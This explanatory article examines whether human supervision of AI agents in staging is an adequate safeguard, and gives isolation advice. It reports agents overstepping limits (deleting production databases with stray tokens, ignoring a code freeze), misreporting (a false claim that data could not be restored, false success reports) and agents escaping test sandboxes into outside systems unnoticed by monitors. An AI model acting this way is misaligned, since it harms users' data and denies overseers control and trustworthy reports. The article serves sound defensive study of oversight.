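# Watching AI agents during staged testing: whether human supervision is an adequate safeguard

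## Staging, production and the ways a person can watch an agent

To supervise an AI agent during staged testing, a developer lets it work in a copy of the live system, watches what it does, and steps in when something looks wrong. The aim is to catch mistakes before they can reach real users or data. This combines two older practices, testing software changes away from users and keeping a person at hand to override automated machinery. But an agent chooses its own steps, which makes it harder to predict than most earlier software and machinery, so it is an open question whether a team can rely on the person watching.

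### A coding task, step by step

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, says that no definition is universally accepted, but that most include some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. Each action is a tool call, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request to another service.

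Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. The developer types one instruction, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the code file and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass, so it reports that it has fixed the bug and stops. The agent made five tool calls without the developer choosing any of them, and a bigger job can take dozens.

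An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request for a tool call. The program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to work out its next request. The model must request any dangerous action before the program executes it, so a team can place a person or an automatic check between the two steps. An automatic check is a program, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an action before it runs.

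When the supervisor (the person responsible for watching the agent and stepping in, usually a developer) refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call. Anthropic notes that the agent then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so the supervisor still has to look at what it does next.

### Why teams keep a copy of the live system

Software teams usually run a change through a series of environments before releasing it to the public. Each environment is a set of machines on which the program runs. The last is production, the live system with real users and real data. The one before it is staging, a copy of the live system where the team tests changes before users depend on them. Release is the step from staging into production.

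The reasons for separating test systems from live ones predate AI agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, gives two. Separation protects the live system from unplanned events during development and testing, and it lets a team keep the live system stable while still changing the test system. The barrier, which can be separate machines or software partitions, should be strong enough to keep test activity from affecting live operations and live information from accidentally entering the test environment. NIST also wants the test environment to mirror the live one as far as practicable, so that test results are representative.

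Making a test environment realistic can conflict with keeping it safe. For example, a perfect copy of an online shop would charge real credit cards. IMDA advises teams that test agents to reproduce production as closely as possible, but to weigh that realism against the risk of giving an agent premature access to tools that affect the real world.

With agents, "release" can mean releasing the agent's work or releasing the agent itself. When a coding agent has fixed a bug in staging, the fix goes into production and the agent may stay in staging. Users get the same code that the supervisor could inspect. When a team releases a customer-service agent, the agent goes into production, where it will choose new actions in response to requests that nobody tested. A clean run in staging is therefore only a sample of its behaviour. Because agents can behave differently between runs, IMDA recommends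 repeated tests before release and a gradual rollout afterwards.

### Approval prompts, live watching and after-the-fact review

Suppose the agent in the auth.ts task had blamed the failures on stale data and decided to empty the database the tests use. The developer's options would depend on when they found out.

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. The developer sees the command before it runs and can refuse one that would, for example, delete a database. This is the surest way for a person to stop an action before it has any effect, but it covers only the actions that trigger a prompt. One approval may also allow more than the person intends. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, approval to edit files lasts for the rest of the session, and approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system)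 is permanent for that project or command, according to IMDA.

Live watching means following an agent's actions as they happen, with the power to stop it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes two ways to interrupt. Pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress, while typing a correction lets the running calls finish before the agent reads it. A developer can press Escape in time if they spot the agent's plan to empty the database, but may well be too late if they notice only when the command appears, since a small database can be emptied within a second. Stopping the agent at that point can still prevent its next actions, such as filling the tables with invented records.

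After-the-fact review means checking what an agent did or produced once it has finished. If the agent has emptied a database, the reviewer can still reject its code to keep the mistake out of production, and can restore the data if a backup exists. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, which makes edits easy to reverse, but Anthropic warns that the snapshots do not cover changes to databases, outside services or deployments. A review comes too late to help if the action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects.

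Supervision can also begin before the agent starts the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight work, drawn from interviews with developers, including setting limits in advance and planning the task with the agent.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person who answers approval prompts is *in the loop* because the agent waits for their answer. A person who watches live is *on the loop* because the agent proceeds unless they stop it. If the person is distracted or away, the agent stays paused in the first case and continues unsupervised in the second. Someone who reviews the run afterward is outside the loop for the run itself, but in the loop for the release if it requires their approval.

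Many arrangements mix the two. IMDA lists four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. The second level requires approval for significant steps, such as any write to a database, and the third only for critical ones, such as deleting the database. At the loosest level, the agent needs no approval, and a person may audit its actions later.

Debates about robotic weapons used both terms more than a decade ago. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, while one with a human on the loop does so under an operator who can override it. "Human in the loop" has since entered US policy on nuclear weapons, as DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The End of the Loop*, and it appeals partly because it is a simple way to express how people relate to automated processes.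 But both terms describe a person's position and leave open whether the person accomplishes anything there, so a developer who clicks "allow" without reading is still in the loop. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited, and cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who wrote that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

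Some writers on software now use "on the loop" in another sense. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) uses it for people who improve the specifications, checks and guidance around an agent, whereas people in the loop inspect its output line by line and become a bottleneck. Morris's approach may be good for productivity, but someone on the loop in this sense need not be present when the agent runs, so the older meaning is the relevant one for stopping an agent.

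Human supervision has been shifting from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users had stopped approving each action and interrupted more often, and top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. More recent versions of Claude Code also start interactive sessions in a mode where, according to Anthropic, an automatic check reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Users who want to approve file edits and shell commands themselves must switch to manual mode.

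### Two jobs that watching does

In staging, a supervisor may be there to learn about faults before release or to prevent harm during the test. People can easily credit watching with both when it achieves only one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general. Its "real-time oversight" halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, while "systemic oversight" changes the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm.

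When the aim is to learn about an agent's faults, people can notice them late, as long as they do so before release. In one trial that IMDA reports, run by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. The testers went through the log of its reasoning and found that it sometimes judged such details relevant and sometimes presumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. Nobody had to catch the errors as they happened, because the team could use the log afterwards to write better instructions.

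In another trial in the same programme, the testers had the agent talk to a chatbot they had rigged with malicious instructions, and in some instances the agent went to whatever web address the chatbot gave it. This was a useful finding in a planned test, but if a real attacker had run the chatbot, the visit itself could have done the damage, and a supervisor would have had to stop the agent before the page loaded. IMDA considers such prevention generally difficult because agents make decisions faster than oversight can detect and block the bad ones.

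How much harm a supervisor has to prevent depends on how well staging is isolated from live systems. If it were completely isolated, an agent could damage only the copy, and the supervisor could concentrate on learning from the test. But staging systems often connect to live services and data, and a mistake during the test can cause real damage through any of those connections.

### The chain from fault to correction

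An error stays out of production only if it shows up in staging, the supervisor notices it and understands it, and someone acts on it. Take one fault that the agent, or the code it wrote, would cause in production. Let $S$ be the event that the fault shows up during staging, $N$ that the supervisor notices it, $U$ that the supervisor understands what it means, and $A$ that someone acts on it effectively before release. If watching is the only safeguard, then

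$$P(\text{fault stays out}) = P(S)\times P(N\mid S)\times P(U\mid S,N)\times P(A\mid S,N,U)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that".

$P(S)$ is a property of the test. Some faults appear only with the odd data of real customers, under the load of thousands of users, or after a rare sequence of choices by the agent. If staging never produces those conditions, the faults won't occur there, and even the most attentive supervisor can't see them.

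$P(N\mid S)$ depends on both the supervisor's attention and the trace, the record of the agent's steps that the supervisor sees. The trace has to contain a sign of trouble, and the supervisor has to pick it out from the routine steps around it.

The term $P(U\mid S,N)$ is there because a person can notice an event without understanding it. A developer may see that the agent changed a test and that the test now passes, and think the agent succeeded, when it actually removed the part of the test that was failing.

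$P(A\mid S,N,U)$ depends on whether the supervisor has permission to halt the work, a control that halts it, and enough time and willingness to use that control. A correct diagnosis does not help if it is in a message that nobody opens.

Gaube and colleagues list much the same conditions, based on research on human oversight: the right information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and the intervention must be feasible. Their framework mainly concerns systems already doing their real task. Testing in a copy adds the first factor, the chance that the fault appears there at all.

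Since each factor is at most one, the product cannot exceed the smallest of them. A more attentive supervisor therefore cannot make up for an unrepresentative test, and even a perfect test is not enough if the supervisor has no way to stop the agent. The conditions attached to the probabilities also matter. A team that measures how often its developers notice glaring faults cannot use that figure for subtle ones, which may be both less likely to appear in staging and harder to see when they do.

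When the goal is to prevent harm during the test, the first factor drops out of the formula because a dangerous action is assumed to be already under way in staging. The last factor becomes stricter because someone must act before the action takes effect, so noticing and understanding it must both happen within the same few seconds.

The product does not account for false alarms. A supervisor who refused everything would let no faults through but would never release anything.

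### What would count as adequate

Hardly any real arrangement will bring that product to one, so some risk will almost always remain. A safeguard is adequate if that risk is acceptable given the worst harm the agent could do, and if there is evidence for that judgement.

The worst harm depends mainly on the agent's tools and permissions. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and the factors it lists as raising impact include access to sensitive data, the ability to change data as well as read it, and actions that are hard to reverse. For example, an agent can reschedule a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email it sent outside the company. A supervisor with a given catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that a person or program blocks) could therefore be adequate for a scheduling agent but far from adequate for one that can delete customer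 records. Whoever answers for the damage has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, since the formula does not set a limit.

A supervisor's presence and a clean record, though often cited, are not enough evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. A clean record does little to dispel that illusion. IMDA notes that when people rarely reject or change an agent's actions, they may be rubber-stamping them. The low rate may equally mean that the agent is good. An inattentive supervisor whose agent happens to avoid mistakes leaves the same record as a careful supervisor of a sound agent. The two can be distinguished only through cases in which something did go wrong, either by accident or because the team arranged it.

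## Which errors a watching developer catches

The main reason for developers to watch an agent is that they usually know more about the result they want than their instructions contain. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects. One explained that a plan cannot capture the whole intent, so the agent fills some gaps by guessing. Automatic tests often miss a wrong guess because they check only what someone thought to write down, but the developer can recognise that it conflicts with what they wanted.

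### From a wrong turn to a test

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give an example from the logs of real coding sessions. A developer asked for pagination, meaning a list split into separate pages, but the agent took it to mean a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls. A developer watching such a run expects code for page links. When the trace shows code that responds to scrolling, they can tell the agent has misread the task, even if the code is flawless. They can then stop the agent before it builds more on the mistake.

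A developer needs more knowledge to spot a wrong approach than to spot an unrequested change. Some agents in these sessions blamed the cache (a store of temporary files) for build failures caused by a fault in one file. A developer who remembers which file they changed last would find it odd that the agent was clearing the cache. Agents also sometimes treated a question about the code as permission to change it, and a developer who only asked a question knows that any edit is wrong.

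A developer who catches an error then has to correct the agent. The developers in Park's study sometimes sent another prompt while the agent kept working, but if the problem was fundamental, they stopped the run and went back to planning. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that redirecting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

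A correction helps with later runs only if the developer records it. In the pagination example, they could write a test that opens page two and checks that the right items appear. They could also add a rule to a file of standing instructions for the agent, as some developers in Park's study did.

Tests are more dependable than rules because they can catch an error even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions, but they cover only the failures their author had in mind. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, had an agent log its mistakes on one project, and in 19 of the 64 incidents the agent had broken a rule despite an earlier correction. A month later, Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, reported that automatic checks had removed the need for reminders, but that someone still had to click through every finished feature to find what didn't work.

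Anthropic's engineers followed much of this sequence when they built Claude's Research feature, in which one agent plans a search and creates others to carry it out in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* covers its path from prototype to production. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, the engineers set up simulations in which agents worked step by step with the production tools and instructions. They saw some agents keep searching after they had found enough, some repeat the same queries and some choose the wrong tools. The engineers then adjusted the prompts.

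A check of the final answers could easily have missed the needless searches, since an agent can waste an hour and still answer correctly. But these engineers were running the agents to find faults, and a developer who mainly wants the task finished may watch less closely.

### What developers correct, and when

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from public software projects and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread the developer's intent in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. Some episodes fell into more than one category. In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust, and just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

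Tang and colleagues argue that developers bear the burden of these errors before they can spread. In support, they note that where the log showed a problem being resolved, the agent needed the developer's objection in 91% of cases and corrected itself in only 3%. But an episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so the method largely guarantees a high figure. The logs also leave out every error that nobody noticed, so they show what kinds of errors people catch but not what proportion.

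Most objections come after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46%, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt, so much of this supervision is a quick review after each turn. A review at that point can still keep a fault out of production, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the test.

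### Why developers say they step in

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. They recruited in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed too quickly. About 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. The researchers did not aim for a representative sample, and they relied on developers' own accounts of their habits.

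In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

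Agents probably misunderstand tasks far more often than they try to delete something important. The survey did not count how often either happened, so its answers do not show that developers are twice as good at noticing misunderstandings as at noticing risky commands. The answers do support the case for watching, because the top three reasons are all errors that a developer can recognise by knowing what they asked for.

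### Reviewing code and reviewing actions

Code stays on the screen, so a developer can reread the diff (a list of the lines that changed) and ask a colleague about it. To review an action before it runs, the developer has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent looking for a setting might open a file that also contains passwords. The passwords would then be in its trace, and may have gone to the company that runs the model, but the diff would show only a harmless one-line fix.

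Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code did not necessarily review the agents' actions closely. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey was too small to rule out a real one.

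The 61% figure may overstate the problem because it includes developers who approved only one of the survey's seven types of action, such as internet access, without close review. Quick approval can also be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk. But 21% of respondents often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, which is harder to excuse.

Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with several types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve an action. However, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and did not compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so a harmful action that gets past the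 approval prompt may never be reviewed again.

Developers who knew about the dangers did not approve actions more carefully either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more casually. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the awareness or the casual approval came first, but these results give little support for relying on warnings about past incidents.

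### Seventeen developers who rarely watched

Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose interviews took place in July and August 2025, got a different impression of how common live watching is. They spoke to 17 developers with experience of using agents at work and identified four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before the agent gets a task, for example with a list of things it must never delete.
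- *Co-planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* is live watching.
- *Post hoc review* is after-the-fact review, which the developers discussed most.

Developers rarely watched the agent live, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. Those who did look only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long.

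The developers had to make up for this when they reviewed the work afterward, but they took shortcuts there too. One was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That works only if the tests check for what the developer wanted, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. If it implements pagination as endless scrolling, it may well write a test that scrolls, and the test will pass.

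Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan. This was risky, because the developers in Tang's logs often complained that agents had not followed instructions. Others skimmed the output or the agent's summary for anything odd. When the material was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they had little knowledge of Go to judge it by.

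### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used different standards for watching. Someone who glances at the screen now and then can truthfully say in a survey that they watch the output and intervene when needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked open questions about what people did while the agent was running, and participants described glancing at it occasionally.

The samples also differed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. For production software, the interviewees usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less, and Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is a key reason they seldom watched. Wu's respondents came from 25 countries and answered a year later, when agents could handle longer jobs. But longer jobs may explain only part of the difference, since the median turn in Baumann's 2026 logs was still about 20 seconds.

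Other research suggests that both findings can be true of the same people. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors, and eleven said they switched to other work while it ran. Park and colleagues saw the same alternation. One developer would read the trace for a while, do something else, then come back and stop the agent if something seemed seriously wrong.

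Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. These respondents may still do very little live watching, because approval prompts and after-the-fact review also keep an agent from running entirely on autopilot. Most likely, many developers watch some of the time and few follow a run from start to finish.

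### What part-time watching catches and misses

A developer who watches only some of the time can still catch an error that persists. One of Pu's interviewees stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". An agent that makes such a mistake, or builds the wrong feature, may continue for many steps, and a developer who knows the task may need only one look to notice the error.

False reports of success are harder to catch from the trace because it ends with the message the developer hoped for. In Wu's survey, 41% of respondents said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The developer has to try the feature to find out whether it works.

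Flaws in plausible code can survive a careful reading, and about half of Wu's respondents found them difficult to spot. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code from their sessions. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Yet users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session. The two groups may have been writing different sorts of software, but frequent objections do not guarantee secure code.

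An action can also look right but be wrong because of a fact missing from the trace. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, describes an agent that helped the software company Rootly move its feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on and off, to a new provider. The agent did most of the job well but flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system because it did not know which provider the company was using then. A feature was broken in staging for hours before anyone noticed. To catch the error live, a developer would have had to remember the state of the migration and spot one wrong change among many correct ones.

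Watching only part of the time is least useful against brief actions with lasting effects, such as emptying a database, because they may be over before the developer next looks.

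## Keeping the test environment cut off from production

A developer who watches an agent only part of the time depends on staging being cut off from production, so that any action they miss can damage only the test copy.

### How staging stays connected to production

A team may keep its staging and production environments in one account with a hosting company and manage both through the same API, an interface through which programs send commands to a service. Whatever the environments are called, an agent in staging stays out of production only if it has no credentials that work there or no network route to it.

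Many of the remaining connections between staging and production began as conveniences. If the two share a password, a program pointed at the wrong database logs in without an error. A developer may have saved an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, without knowing that it grants far more access than the job required. The two environments may also share a disk. Open network access lets an agent use any password or token it finds and reach systems that belong to strangers. Backups stored with the data do not give the agent a way into production, but an accident that destroys the data also destroys the backups, so the team cannot undo the mistake.

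### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

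The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, which required no confirmation. In about nine seconds, the command deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether the data could be recovered. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent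 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Railway confirmed most of this in its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explained that deletions through the company's website took effect after 48 hours, while the API deleted volumes at once. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups it kept at another site.

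PocketOS had little reason to count on that rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In a post published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and gave 23 April as the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April, but Leib's account implies that the deletion happened on the day the post was published.

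It is harder to establish whether anyone was watching. Crane's post does not mention it. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane went through the session log on camera, reports that the agent did not ask for permission and worked far faster than Crane could review. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A blurb for the same interview, *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, describes Crane as "watching" the agent delete the database, but that may be a figure of speech. Nobody approved the deletion, and there is no good evidence that anyone was following the trace when it happened. The incident is therefore a poor test of live monitoring, but it shows how much damage one forgotten token can do.

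When asked afterward to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may be true, but a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match the actual cause.

### Instructions and supervision in two similar cases

PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The instructions did not help, because they were only text for the model to read, and the token still worked.

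The same weakness had already affected the software investor Jason Lemkin in July 2025. He had told a coding agent from the company Replit to change nothing during a code freeze, a period in which a team makes no changes to its software. The system did not enforce that instruction, and the agent deleted the production database, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The agent then said that the earlier version could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and got the data back. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account. After an accident, a team should check the state of its data directly, because the agent's account may be wrong.

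The owner of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, let its production database be deleted while he was watching. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how, on the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases. Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

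Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform began to build everything again as if nothing existed. Live watching worked at first, as Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates.

He then gave the agent an archive from the old computer and did not notice when it replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. The agent said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. He thought the plan was logical and let it continue. The command deleted the course platform, including its database and the automatic backups he could see. AWS found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

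Grigorev saw the dangerous step before it ran, but he did not know about the state file, so he could not tell what the command would delete. Separate infrastructure would still have protected the course platform.

### Agents that left the laboratories' test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI had intended to seal off their agents, and both disclosed in 2026 that some had reached other organisations' systems.

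Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The models gained access to the real systems of three organisations, mostly believing these were part of the exercise. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, while another recognised this and carried on.

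The earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed them for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected anything.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Spot checks are a weak defence against such rare events. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact.

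According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents got through the barrier around their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the environment was allowed to contact. They reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw the agents using the internet, which was forbidden. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the tests resumed after the security team made repairs. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company's co-founder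 later said it had suspected a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

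Even a researcher who expects an escape attempt may not see it happen. In a test reported in April 2026, Anthropic instructed its Claude Mythos Preview model to try to leave its test environment. The model succeeded, and the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

In most of these incidents, the agent was stuck before it did something dangerous. The PocketOS agent had credentials that did not match, and Grigorev's agent had just reported that it could not finish the cleanup another way. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model could not reach its intended target. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach had never been solved by any OpenAI model. It is therefore worth checking before a run that the agent's logins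 work and that the task is possible, and watching a blocked agent more closely than one making steady progress.

### Separate accounts and stray secrets

Before testing, developers should give staging its own hosting account, storage and passwords. To check the separation, a developer can log in with the agent's credentials and list every visible server, database and disk. None should belong to production, and the staging password should fail on the production database. Shared storage can be hard to recognise from a list, so the developer should also write a harmless marker record in staging and look for it in production. If it appears there, the two environments share data.

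Separate accounts do not help if a production key is still in a folder the agent can read. The next step is to search everything the agent can reach, including settings files, command history and old versions of the code. Secret scanners, which look for text resembling passwords and tokens, can do most of this. A developer can test the scanner by planting a fake token in an unrelated file and checking whether the scanner reports it.

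If the search finds a real key, the team should cancel it and confirm that the service rejects it, because deleting the file may leave other copies. Running the agent on a fresh virtual machine with only the project's files leaves much less to search. Abdelwahab also recommends a connection to Railway that issues short-lived tokens through a browser login, so no token has to stay on the disk.

### Permissions and network limits

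The credentials that the agent does need should follow the principle of least privilege, allowing only the actions the task requires. Crane knew what the PocketOS token was for but not what it could do, so a team should test permissions instead of inferring them from a token's purpose. For example, a developer can create an empty volume outside the staging project and try to delete it with the agent's token. The service should refuse, and if the task involves no deletion, it should also refuse to delete an empty volume inside staging. The test volumes must be disposable, because a token with too many permissions will delete them.

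Restricting network access makes a forgotten key less useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run security evaluations with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the testers should keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. An ordinary coding agent may need a few more connections, such as one for downloading software packages, but the team can allow those by name and block the rest.

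A developer can check the block by trying to open a public website and connect to the production database from inside the test environment. Both attempts should fail. Anthropic wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and such a check could have exposed the open connection in its own incidents. Anthropic also recommends telling the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access, because a false claim can lead the model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

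OpenAI had tested its environment before the agents found a way out, so a simple connection test would not have been enough there. For security evaluations, Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for an escape route. This should be done under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. That is probably excessive for a team whose agent edits web pages, but the team can still keep its list of permitted services short.

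Sometimes the network cannot separate staging from production. An agent that manages staging through Railway's API must be able to reach an API that also controls production. In that case, only the token's permissions keep the two apart, so testing those permissions matters even more.

### Independent backups and delayed deletion

Any of these barriers can fail, so the team also needs a way to recover. The consultancy LMG Security suggests asking whether an agent with access to production could wipe the backups too. To prevent this, the team can keep a backup in a separate account whose credentials are not on any machine the agent uses. To test the separation, a developer can put a dummy file in the backup store and try to delete it with production credentials. The deletion should fail.

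The team also has to know that the backup works. Grigorev now has a program that restores a copy of the database every night, runs a simple query on it, and keeps it available until the next copy replaces it. A query that only counts records shows that the database opens, but not that the data are recent. The developer should also check the date of the newest record, since the backup that PocketOS first fell back on was three months old.

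Delayed deletion keeps data recoverable for a set time after a delete command. Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. A developer can test the delay by deleting a disposable volume that contains a few records, restoring it and checking that the records are still there. The test has to use the same route as the agent. Before Railway's change, a test through the website would have succeeded and left the team wrongly confident about the API.

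The agent must not be able to turn off deletion protection. Grigorev enabled it in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that someone can still remove it with a typed command. The developer should try to remove it from the disposable volume using the agent's credentials, and the service should deny the request.

Finally, someone has to notice the loss while the data can still be recovered. With a 48-hour delay before deletion becomes permanent, data deleted on a Friday afternoon are lost by Sunday afternoon. A team that does not work weekends needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at home. It can test the alert by deleting another disposable volume on a Saturday.

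## Whether good behaviour in staging predicts good behaviour in production

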